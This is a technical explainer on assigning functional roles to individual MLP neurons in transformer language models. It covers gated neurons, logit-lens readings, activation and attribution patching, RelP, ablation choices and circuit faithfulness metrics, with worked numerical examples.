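# Localising functional roles to individual neurons in transformer language models

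## What a neuron is and what it means to give it a role

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such a network gets from input to output by analysing its learned weights and the numbers it computes along the way. Some of them work at the smallest scale available, the single neuron, and try to say what each one does. Researchers made progress sooner on attention heads, a larger kind of component. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked mostly on models without neurons. They reported much less progress on the blocks that contain the neurons, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

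### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP blocks

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on, each token position carries one running vector, called the residual stream. The model has a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The heads and MLP blocks read the residual stream and add their outputs back to it. Because they never overwrite the stream, they can remove earlier material only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this.

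After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each vocabulary token, called the token's unembedding vector. Each dot product is that token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because components contribute by addition, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the final logits as a sum with one term for each head, each MLP block and the original embedding.

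An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. At position $i$ it computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including its own, and then adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. After "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for instance, a head can bring information about Dallas to the last position, where the model has to produce the answer.

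An MLP block moves nothing between positions. It takes the vector $x$ at one position, expands it into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each number there, and projects the result back down. A neuron is one of those hidden numbers, after the nonlinearity and before the output projection. In a plain MLP, leaving out bias terms,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u).$$

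Neuron $u$ has input weights $w^{\text{in}}_u$, which determine when it activates, and output weights $w^{\text{out}}_u$, which are a fixed vector. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation $n_u$ and adds the result to the residual stream. The block's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons.

Most current models use a gated version from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The commonest variant is SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. The sum over neurons stays the same, but each neuron now has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

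$$n_u = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\,(x \cdot w^{\text{up}}_u), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Swish is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. Suppose the gate's dot product is 3, which Swish turns into about 2.86. If the other dot product is 0.7, the activation is 2.0. If it is −0.7, the activation is −2.0 and the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. A ReLU neuron in a plain MLP can't do this, because ReLU sets every negative number to zero. A description based only on a gated neuron's highest activations may therefore miss what the neuron does when its activation is negative.

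### Keys, values and the logit lens

A popular way to read the equations comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call the input weights a key and the output weights a value. The key matches some pattern in the preceding text, and the value encodes what tends to come next. (Attention heads have their own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

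To test the first half, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

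Three out of 25 is a low threshold, and only one person annotated each neuron. The paper's only fully annotated example also shows why labels need caution. Most of the texts that activate this layer-5 neuron end in the word "press", but some are about players pressing buttons and others are about post-match press conferences. The annotator recorded "press/news related" as a second pattern. The neuron looks more like a detector for the string "press", which also appears in texts about news.

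The second half required a way to turn an output vector into words. The logit lens does this by treating an internal vector as if it were the final residual stream, computing its dot product with every token's unembedding vector to find the tokens that score highest and lowest. Researchers first applied it to the residual stream at intermediate layers to follow how a prediction develops, but it works the same way on one neuron's output weights.

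If a neuron has activation 2.0 and its output vector has a dot product of 0.3 with the unembedding vector of "Austin", it adds 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the logit of "Austin", before the final normalisation. The normalisation divides the whole residual stream by a measure of its size, so if that size is 3, the 0.6 shrinks to 0.2. A logit gain of 0.6 multiplies a token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 1.8, and a gain of 0.2 by only about 1.2. The neuron's effect on the probability of "Austin" also depends on how much it changes the other tokens' logits. If its output vector had a dot product of 0.3 with every token's unembedding vector, it would raise all the logits equally and the probabilities wouldn't change.

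Geva and colleagues compared the top token of each output vector with the word that followed in the neuron's strongest triggering example. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose, to at most 3.5%. This is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, and requiring an exact match on one example is a strict test. Still, the result is weak evidence that each neuron pairs a pattern with its continuation, and it comes from one small ReLU model.

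The lens also captures only the direct route from a neuron to the logits. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in the last MLP block have no other route (normalisation aside), whereas earlier neurons can also act through any later layer that reads their output. An output vector that looks like gibberish under the lens may therefore still be useful to a later component. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that even where it seems to work, the model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

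### The three parts of a role claim

Calling a neuron a "capital-city neuron" can mean that it activates on questions about capitals, that it writes a vector that raises the logits of city names, or that the model's answers to those questions depend on it. Giving a neuron a full functional role means claiming all three, and any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

A neuron might activate on every question about capitals but write a vector that has nothing to do with cities and that no later layer uses, so deleting it would change nothing. Another neuron might have output weights that promote "Paris" and "Austin" but activate only on football results, never on questions about capitals. A third might have nearly the same activation on all text and output weights that favour no city, yet setting it to zero would ruin the model's answers about capitals along with everything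 else the model does.

Each part therefore needs its own evidence. Example texts provide evidence about what activates a neuron, and output weights provide evidence about what it writes. Researchers have to intervene to test dependence, usually by ablation, which means fixing the neuron's activation at zero, at its average, or at its value on another input and measuring how the output changes. The claim has to specify the inputs used for this measurement, because otherwise the always-on neuron from the last paragraph would count as a specialist in capitals.

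In real models too, a neuron can have some parts of a role without the others. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neurons that respond cleanly to one of the two numbers in an arithmetic problem but whose output weights often don't point to the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a case where the third part is in doubt. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and sorted 23 neurons into six groups using automatically generated descriptions of what activates them. They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of some other state, as expected from the group's label. The group with descriptions about states in general fitted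 its label just as well, but steering it didn't change the model's top prediction.

The "state" neurons may still have an effect, because the top prediction can stay the same while the underlying probabilities change. They were also included in the analysis because a gradient-based estimate scored them as important. Still, the label alone would have given no reason to doubt their role.

A model often depends only weakly on any single neuron simply because so many are active at once. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. For at least 68% of inputs, the top token of the block's summed output differed from the top token of every individual neuron in the block.

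### Why neurons might be the right unit, and why they might not

Neurons are the coordinate axes of the hidden layer's vector space. The usual reason for studying these directions rather than mixtures of them is that the nonlinearity makes them special. Ferrando and colleagues start with a network that has no nonlinearity, $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. Inserting any rotation $O$ and its inverse between the two matrices changes the hidden values but not the output, since $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2 = xW_1W_2$. The original axes are therefore not special in this network.

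An elementwise nonlinearity makes a network's computation depend on the axes along which it acts. For example, ReLU turns the hidden values 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes √2 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The elementwise multiplication in a gated MLP has the same effect. The residual stream has no such operation, so in theory its coordinates are arbitrary. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* examines evidence that these coordinates do have some special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which normalises each dimension separately during training.

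A privileged basis makes a model's features (the properties of the input that it represents) more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies an opposing pressure. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

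Their opening example has five features and two dimensions. When the features are usually active together, the network keeps the two most important ones, gives each its own dimension and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is on at strength 1, a readout along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is off. The network has to filter out or tolerate that interference, which it can do as long as features rarely occur together.

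If language models do this in their hidden layers, a typical neuron takes part in many features and will look polysemantic, meaning that it activates on several unrelated kinds of input. The inputs must be unrelated, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses, because a neuron that activates on both cats and dogs might just be a neuron for pets. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and warned that it was very unclear which findings would generalise to language models. Finding a polysemantic neuron also doesn't show that a model has too few neurons for its features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which accidents of random initialisation produce such neurons even when neurons outnumber features. Concern about polysemanticity led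 many researchers to move from neurons to features learned by a second network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder).

### Circuits at two resolutions

Understanding a neuron's role usually requires knowing which components supply its input and use its output. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with their connections, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. In a head-level circuit, the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, while a neuron-level circuit splits the MLP blocks into individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues first located the heads and blocks that matter for arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, then examined individual neurons in the middle and late blocks.

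Neurons are a much finer unit of analysis than attention heads. Meta's published configuration for Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons, or 448 neurons per head. But the units also differ in capacity, because a head in this model can write anywhere in a 128-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, while a neuron can only scale one fixed vector up or down.

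The search for a circuit starts from 1,056 candidate nodes at head level, counting the 32 MLP blocks, and from 459,776 at neuron level. Arora and colleagues also treat the same neuron at different token positions as separate nodes, so a ten-token prompt has about 4.6 million neuron nodes, not counting the connections between them.

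## Finding the neurons that matter for a task

Because models have so many neurons, researchers start with a behaviour and look for the neurons that contribute to it. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, choose a number that measures the model's answer, and score each neuron at each token position by its effect on that number. They then keep the highest-scoring neurons and test them together, because neurons that score well individually may not produce the answer as a set.

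### Prompt pairs and output measures

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied this procedure on single neurons in the Pythia models. In one of their prompt pairs, the first prompt names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and the second names Beijing instead. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. A neuron that helps the model answer "Spain" because of "Barcelona" should behave differently on the second prompt.

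The second prompt largely decides what the search can find. A neuron that promotes country names in general probably has about the same activation on both prompts, so swapping one value for the other changes almost nothing, and the neuron scores near zero however much the model relies on it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, makes the same point about indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing Mary over a name that isn't in the original prompt, which isn't quite the original task.

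Researchers mostly measure the output using the probability of the right answer, its logarithm, or the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China". The logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, but it depends on which wrong answer is chosen, a drawback when several continuations are plausible. Kramár and colleagues used the log probability.

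### Activation patching and its cost

Activation patching measures a neuron's effect directly. Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for its counterpart, $m$ for the output measure and $n$ for one neuron's activation at one token position. The researcher runs the model on $x'$ and stores $n(x')$, then runs it on $x$, overwrites that one activation with the stored value, and lets the later layers recompute. The neuron's effect is the resulting fall in the measure:

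$$E(n) = m(x) - m\big(x;\, n \leftarrow n(x')\big).$$

If the logit difference is 4.6 on the original prompt and 4.1 after the swap, the neuron's effect is 0.5. A negative effect means that the neuron was lowering the logit difference. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on $x'$ and inserting the neuron's activation from $x$. This tests whether the neuron can restore the answer, whereas the first swap tests whether replacing its activation weakens the answer, and the two results may differ.

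Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each neuron at each token position, on each prompt pair. For a ten-token prompt in Llama-3-8B, that is about 4.6 million passes per pair, or 460 million for 100 pairs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. Patching every node exactly is infeasible at that size, so researchers estimate the effects.

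### Gradient estimates and where they fail

The cheapest estimate is attribution patching. It multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the slope of the measure at the original prompt:

$$\hat E_{\mathrm{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x) - n(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons, so the method needs three passes instead of millions. It assumes that the measure changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other.

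That assumption fails badly for probabilities. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and the correct token's logit is 4.6 higher, which gives it a probability of 0.99. One neuron contributes 5 to this gap. Removing it changes the gap to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, a fall of 0.59. The slope of the probability with respect to the gap is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 here, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The gradient also predicts a fall of 0.05 in the log probability, which actually falls by 0.90.

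The logit difference avoids the error here. It is the gap itself, so its slope with respect to the gap is 1, and the gradient correctly predicts a fall of 5. The prediction is exact only if the neuron writes directly to the logits and the final normalisation stays fixed. If the neuron acts through later layers, their nonlinearities can still make the prediction inaccurate.

On a single prompt, the error from the final softmax shrinks every neuron's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. But it distorts the scores when researchers average them over prompts. A prompt on which the model gives the answer a probability of 0.5 has a slope of 0.25, so it counts about 25 times as much as the one above. The average then mostly reflects the neurons that matter when the model is uncertain.

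Kramár and colleagues found another failure that the logit difference doesn't fix. A neuron can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the true total is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero and the neuron falls to the bottom of the ranking. They address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputing every score, and averaging the absolute values. This requires an extra backward pass per layer, but on the Barcelona prompt it recovered the most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed, including one whose direct effect was 12 times its total effect.

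Integrated gradients deals with curvature by averaging the slope along the way from one activation to the other:

$$\hat E_{\mathrm{IG}}(n) = \big(n(x) - n(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n \,=\, n(x') + \alpha\,(n(x) - n(x'))} d\alpha.$$

In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few steps. In the two-token example, five steps give an estimated fall of 0.47 and ten steps give 0.53. Both are much closer to the true fall of 0.59 than the single gradient's estimate of 0.05.

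If only one neuron moved along the path, the exact integral would equal the activation patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but computing it that way would take longer than patching. The method saves time only by moving many neurons together, and then each neuron's score also depends on the other neurons' activations. According to Mueller and colleagues, the number of passes this version needs is the number of steps times the number of layers. With their five steps, that is around 160 passes per prompt for a 32-layer model. A faster variant moves the input embeddings instead and needs only one pass per step.

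### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) goes back to a single backward pass but changes the slopes. It multiplies the same activation difference by the gradient of a simplified model:

$$\hat E_{\mathrm{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x) - n(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}(x)}{\partial n}.$$

The simplified model gives the same output as the real one on prompt $x$, and differs only in treating parts of each nonlinear operation as constants in the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) took the rules for this backward pass in *RelP* from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the method concurrently and applied it to individual MLP neurons. The rules for a Llama-style model are as follows, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

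| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | holds the denominator constant |
| Activation function (Swish) | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | holds $\sigma(z)$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ | holds the attention weights $a_{ij}$ constant |
| Gated product | gate factor × second factor | halves the gradient |

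The rules are meant to make the scores sum to the output. In normalisation, multiplying the whole residual stream by 1.1 leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so if one multiplies each input by its ordinary gradient and sums the results, the total is close to zero even when the output is large. Treating the denominator as constant makes the total equal the output. Swish has a similar problem near $z = -1.28$, where its value is −0.28 but its ordinary gradient is zero, so nothing upstream gets any credit for that value.

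The halving rule corrects for double counting. The example neuron in the previous section had dot products of 3 and 0.7 and an activation of 2.0. With $\sigma(z)$ constant, input times gradient assigns 2.0 to each dot product, for a total of 4.0. Halving gives each 1.0, so the total matches the activation. Without this rule, a score would double at every gated block on its path, and a neuron that acts through three later blocks would score eight times too high relative to one that writes straight to the logits.

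RelP also gives a neuron no credit for changing where later heads attend, because its attention rule treats the attention weights as constants.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 Mary-and-John prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. These scores are for whole MLP blocks, though. Patching a block changes the residual stream far more than patching one neuron does, so the straight-line assumption is more likely to fail. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better on small components for this reason, so attribution patching probably ranks neurons better than the 0.006 suggests.

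Arora and colleagues applied RelP to neurons and evaluated the circuits it selected. It beat integrated gradients in almost every setting they tried, using one backward pass instead of ten. They also ran it without paired prompts by replacing $n(x')$ with zero, so it can be used for behaviours that have no obvious counterpart prompt.

### A shortlist by gradient, then exact patching

Gradients can overestimate or underestimate a neuron's importance, and overestimates are much easier to correct. Exact patching reveals an overestimate as soon as someone checks the neuron, but nobody checks a neuron that seems unimportant. Kramár and colleagues therefore proposed using the gradient only to decide which neurons to patch first.

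Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied this idea to arithmetic in three Llama models. In Llama-3-8B, they looked only at the last token position and at layers from 16 up, because layer 19 was the first where a simple classifier could reliably read the answer from the residual stream at that position. They used attribution patching to pick the top 2,000 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, which reduced the number to patch exactly from about 229,000 to 32,000 for each operation and prompt format. They then patched these candidates exactly, reranked them by average effect, and kept the top 200 per layer.

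Their output measure, which they took over from earlier arithmetic studies, combines two relative changes. With $r$ as the right answer, $r'$ as the answer to the other prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ as probabilities before and after patching,

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right)\right].$$

If patching lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of the other answer from 0.001 to 0.003, the two terms are 0.5 and 2, and the effect is their average, 1.25. Most of that score comes from an answer that is still very improbable, so the measure gives higher scores to neurons that push towards the other answer, whether or not they would change the model's output.

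The ranking rule for the shortlist is also a bit odd. Naganna and colleagues order neurons by the mean of their scores over 100 prompts plus one standard deviation, and say that this favours large and consistent effects. But adding the standard deviation rewards inconsistent effects. A neuron with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 0.7, while a steadier neuron with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets only 0.65. This may be fine for a shortlist, since it keeps neurons that matter only for some sums, and the final ranking uses the mean alone anyway.

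Naganna and colleagues also say that the shortlist preserves the ranking quality of exact patching, but their main text doesn't compare it with a full exact ranking. A cut-off at 14% of the layer leaves a generous margin, and a check from Kramár and colleagues could test whether it's generous enough. They patch random groups of the neurons left off the shortlist and compute a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

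### What to put in a removed neuron's place

Researchers still need to test a selected set of neurons, which means removing many neurons at once. The value that replaces each removed neuron's activation matters more than one might expect.

Zero, the obvious replacement value, is neutral only for a neuron whose activation is usually near zero. If a neuron's activation is close to 4 on all text, later layers have adapted to that value, so setting it to zero disrupts them as well as removing information.

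Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean keeps the neuron at its usual level and removes only its variation. The mean can still be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 4 on the rest has a mean of 2. The mean also preserves information that all the averaged prompts share, so this test can miss neurons that carry it. If researchers average over addition problems, a neuron that indicates that the task is addition keeps its normal value, and replacing its activation appears harmless.

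**Resampling** replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input. If that input is a matched prompt, as in activation patching, the new activation is a value the neuron really takes, but it carries false information. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit difference between "Spain" and "China" on a prompt about Barcelona and subtracts 1 on a prompt about Beijing. Resampling from one prompt to the other changes the difference by 2, while zero ablation changes it by 1. If the inputs are unrelated, the false information is arbitrary and does more damage.

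In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama measured how much damage ablation does when neurons' activations are replaced with different values. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which predicts the next token with 60% accuracy when intact. Accuracy fell to 50% when they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, 48% with zero, and between 18% and 27% with activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Using each neuron's most common value, the method they proposed, did best at 51%. These neurons are the coordinates of an attention head's output, which has no activation function, and most of them centre on zero. The mean and zero are therefore nearly the same for most of them, but may differ more in MLP blocks.

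In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the replacement value also affected which circuits the search found. For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, attribution patching found circuits with an error of 0.03 when it used matched prompts and 0.29 when it used means, where zero is perfect. The final test also used matched prompts, which favours the circuits found with them. Still, the result shows that a set of neurons selected under one kind of ablation can score poorly under another.

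### Faithfulness, completeness and random controls

Let $C$ be the selected set, $\bar C$ everything else, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, and write $m(C)$ for the average output measure when only $C$ is left intact. Then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

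Faithfulness measures whether the set is sufficient for the task, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness measures whether the set is necessary. Despite the name, its ideal value is 0, because removing the set should remove the model's ability to do the task.

Showing that a set of neurons is sufficient for a task doesn't show that it is necessary, or vice versa. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 3.6 for the set alone, so faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the set still gives 3.2, completeness is 0.8, and removing the set has little effect because other neurons can do the same job. A set can also be necessary but not sufficient if it covers only one link in a chain of computation. Removing the set destroys the answer, but the set alone can't produce the answer because its input is missing.

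A faithfulness above 1 isn't a better result either, because it means the set favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when researchers leave out components that work against that answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an average faithfulness of 3.2 for one method's circuits in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary scores, each computed over many circuit sizes: average faithfulness, for finding components that help, and the average distance of faithfulness from 1, for explaining what the model does.

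The scores also depend on how the zero point is set. Naganna and colleagues set it by ablating all attention heads and all MLP neurons, but when they test a set of neurons, they leave the heads and the first 16 layers intact. Even an empty set could then score above zero, since half the model is still running. Their output measure is also lenient because it divides the right answer's logit by the largest logit. A right answer with a logit of 19 still scores 0.95 when a wrong answer has the largest logit, at 20.

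As a control, Naganna and colleagues repeated both tests with random sets of neurons of the same size. Keeping the selected neurons recovered more of the performance than keeping random ones, and removing them did far more harm. The intact heads make the same contribution in both conditions, so the difference comes from the choice of neurons. A stricter control would also match the random neurons for typical activation size, because a random draw may contain many neurons that are barely active at the last token.

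Researchers should run these tests on prompts that were not used to select the neurons, or some neurons will look important by chance. Naganna and colleagues set aside 100 of their 200 prompts for this, and Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

### How well the methods rank neurons

The most direct evidence is still the 2024 study by Kramár and colleagues. They counted the forward passes each method needs to find the neurons with the largest true effects, including the passes used for exact checks. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of neurons and then narrowing the search. It was nearly as good on a pair of unrelated text snippets, so it doesn't seem to need a well-defined task. For neurons, they recommend the corrected version for a single prompt pair and plain attribution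 patching for many pairs, because cancellation tends to affect different neurons on different prompts and averages out.

The study has limits. The Pythia models have plain MLPs rather than the gated ones in Llama, and the neuron experiments used few kinds of prompt. The evaluation covered the order of the scores, not their size. The study also found that some components have a large effect on only one prompt, for instance because they respond to one particular name, and averaging over prompts hides them. This could matter a lot in arithmetic if different neurons handle different sums.

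The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers newer models and more tasks, but it mostly scores connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks. It uses "neuron" to mean any coordinate of any hidden vector. Methods based on integrated gradients did best overall, and plain attribution patching came close. Arora and colleagues added RelP to the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B and call it the best attribution method there, but in their table it ties with plain attribution patching at an average error of 0.08. These results therefore don't show that RelP works better for neurons.

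Exact patching performed inconsistently in the same benchmark. On the Mary-and-John task it had the lowest error for GPT-2, at 0.02, but for Qwen 2.5 0.5B its error was 0.49, against 0.15 for attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked whether each method scored the circuit's connections above the others. Exact patching did so in 28% of comparisons, random scores in 44%, and the best gradient method in 81%. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of this result. It also scores each connection alone, whereas the test removes many at once. If one component can compensate for the loss of another, removing either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant. The second stage of the two-stage procedure has the same limitation, because accurate effects for individual neurons don't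 necessarily identify a good set of neurons.

Teams in the 2025 shared task on this benchmark tried to improve how a set of connections is selected from the scores. One team resampled the prompts and dropped connections whose scores didn't keep a stable sign. Another averaged the scores of several methods. Arad and colleagues report gains, but these are mostly about 0.01 when measured by distance from the full model's behaviour. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the sign filter did much worse than plain attribution patching, with an error of 0.45 compared with 0.09. Checking signs across samples would take little compute for neurons as well, and it would at least identify those whose scores depend on the researcher's choice of prompts.

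## Working out what a chosen neuron responds to and writes

After patching has produced a shortlist of neurons, researchers still have to find out what each one does. In gated models, they can misread both example texts and output weights if they don't keep track of signs.

### Example texts and controlled inputs

The usual first step is to collect the texts that activate a neuron most. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They ranked short excerpts by the neuron's highest activation in each and kept the top ones.

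These lists are quick to read but cover very little of a neuron's activity. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting neurons, lists 16 texts at a time from a sample of 45,734, or about one in 2,900. The neuron may be active at lower levels on many of the others, for reasons that the top texts don't reveal. Sampling texts from the whole range of activations can help. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger does this for GPT-2 Small, with examples from bands such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. If the texts in a neuron's top band are all about Texas but those in its middle band are about various US states, the label "Texas" is too narrow.

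Ordinary texts differ in many ways at once, so it can be hard to tell which difference the neuron responds to. For a task with few variables, researchers can instead vary the inputs systematically. For addition, they can run a prompt for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plot the 10,000 activations as a square image, with the first number on the horizontal axis. A vertical band means that only the first number matters, a diagonal band can mean that the sum matters, and evenly spaced stripes suggest that a remainder matters. Nikankin and colleagues used maps like these to interpret arithmetic neurons. A map shows how the neuron responds to every pair in one prompt format, but not how it responds to other text.

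### Why a gated neuron has two directions

Write $p = x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}$ and $q = x \cdot w^{\text{up}}$ for a gated neuron's two dot products. When $p$ is large and positive, $\mathrm{Swish}(p)$ is close to $p$, so

$$n \approx pq = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2\right].$$

Here $p+q$ and $p-q$ are the dot products of $x$ with the sum $w^{\text{gate}} + w^{\text{up}}$ and the difference $w^{\text{gate}} - w^{\text{up}}$. The activation is strongly positive when $x$ lies mostly along the sum and strongly negative when it lies mostly along the difference. For the neuron from the first section, with dot products of 3 and 0.7, the approximation gives (3.7² − 2.3²)/4 = 2.1, slightly more than the exact activation of 2.0.

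The angle between the two weight vectors determines how strong each response can be. Normalisation gives $x$ a roughly fixed length $R$. If both weight vectors are scaled to length 1 and the cosine between them is $c$, the highest possible activation is about $R^2(1+c)/2$, when $x$ points along their sum, and the lowest is about $-R^2(1-c)/2$, when $x$ points along their difference. At $c = 0.9$ the positive extreme is 19 times as large as the negative one, and the neuron behaves much like a plain one. At $c = 0$ the two extremes are equal in size. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured these cosines in 12 gated models and found that most are near zero, so most neurons can respond about equally strongly in two perpendicular directions.

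A gated neuron therefore needs a list of top texts for each sign. Choi and colleagues kept both lists, which are sometimes related. One of their neurons has strongly negative activations on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest, and strongly positive activations on texts that mention the eastern Sierra or the east coast. The choice of sign is arbitrary, because negating both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged.

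Two lists still aren't always enough, because the approximation assumes an open gate. When $p$ is slightly negative, Swish is slightly negative too, reaching −0.28 at its lowest, and the activation takes the opposite sign from $q$. The signs of the two dot products can therefore combine in four ways. For each combination, *GLUScope* gives its frequency, the average and extreme activations, and the 16 strongest examples.

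Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows why this is useful. Its output vector promotes "again", while its gate and up vectors both point away from "again" and have a cosine similarity of about 0.72. By the formula above, the positive extreme should be about six times as large as the negative one. But the activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, and the gate is open while the input's dot product with the up vector is negative on 67.7% of tokens. The formula gives only the extremes possible over all input directions, and real inputs aren't spread evenly across those directions.

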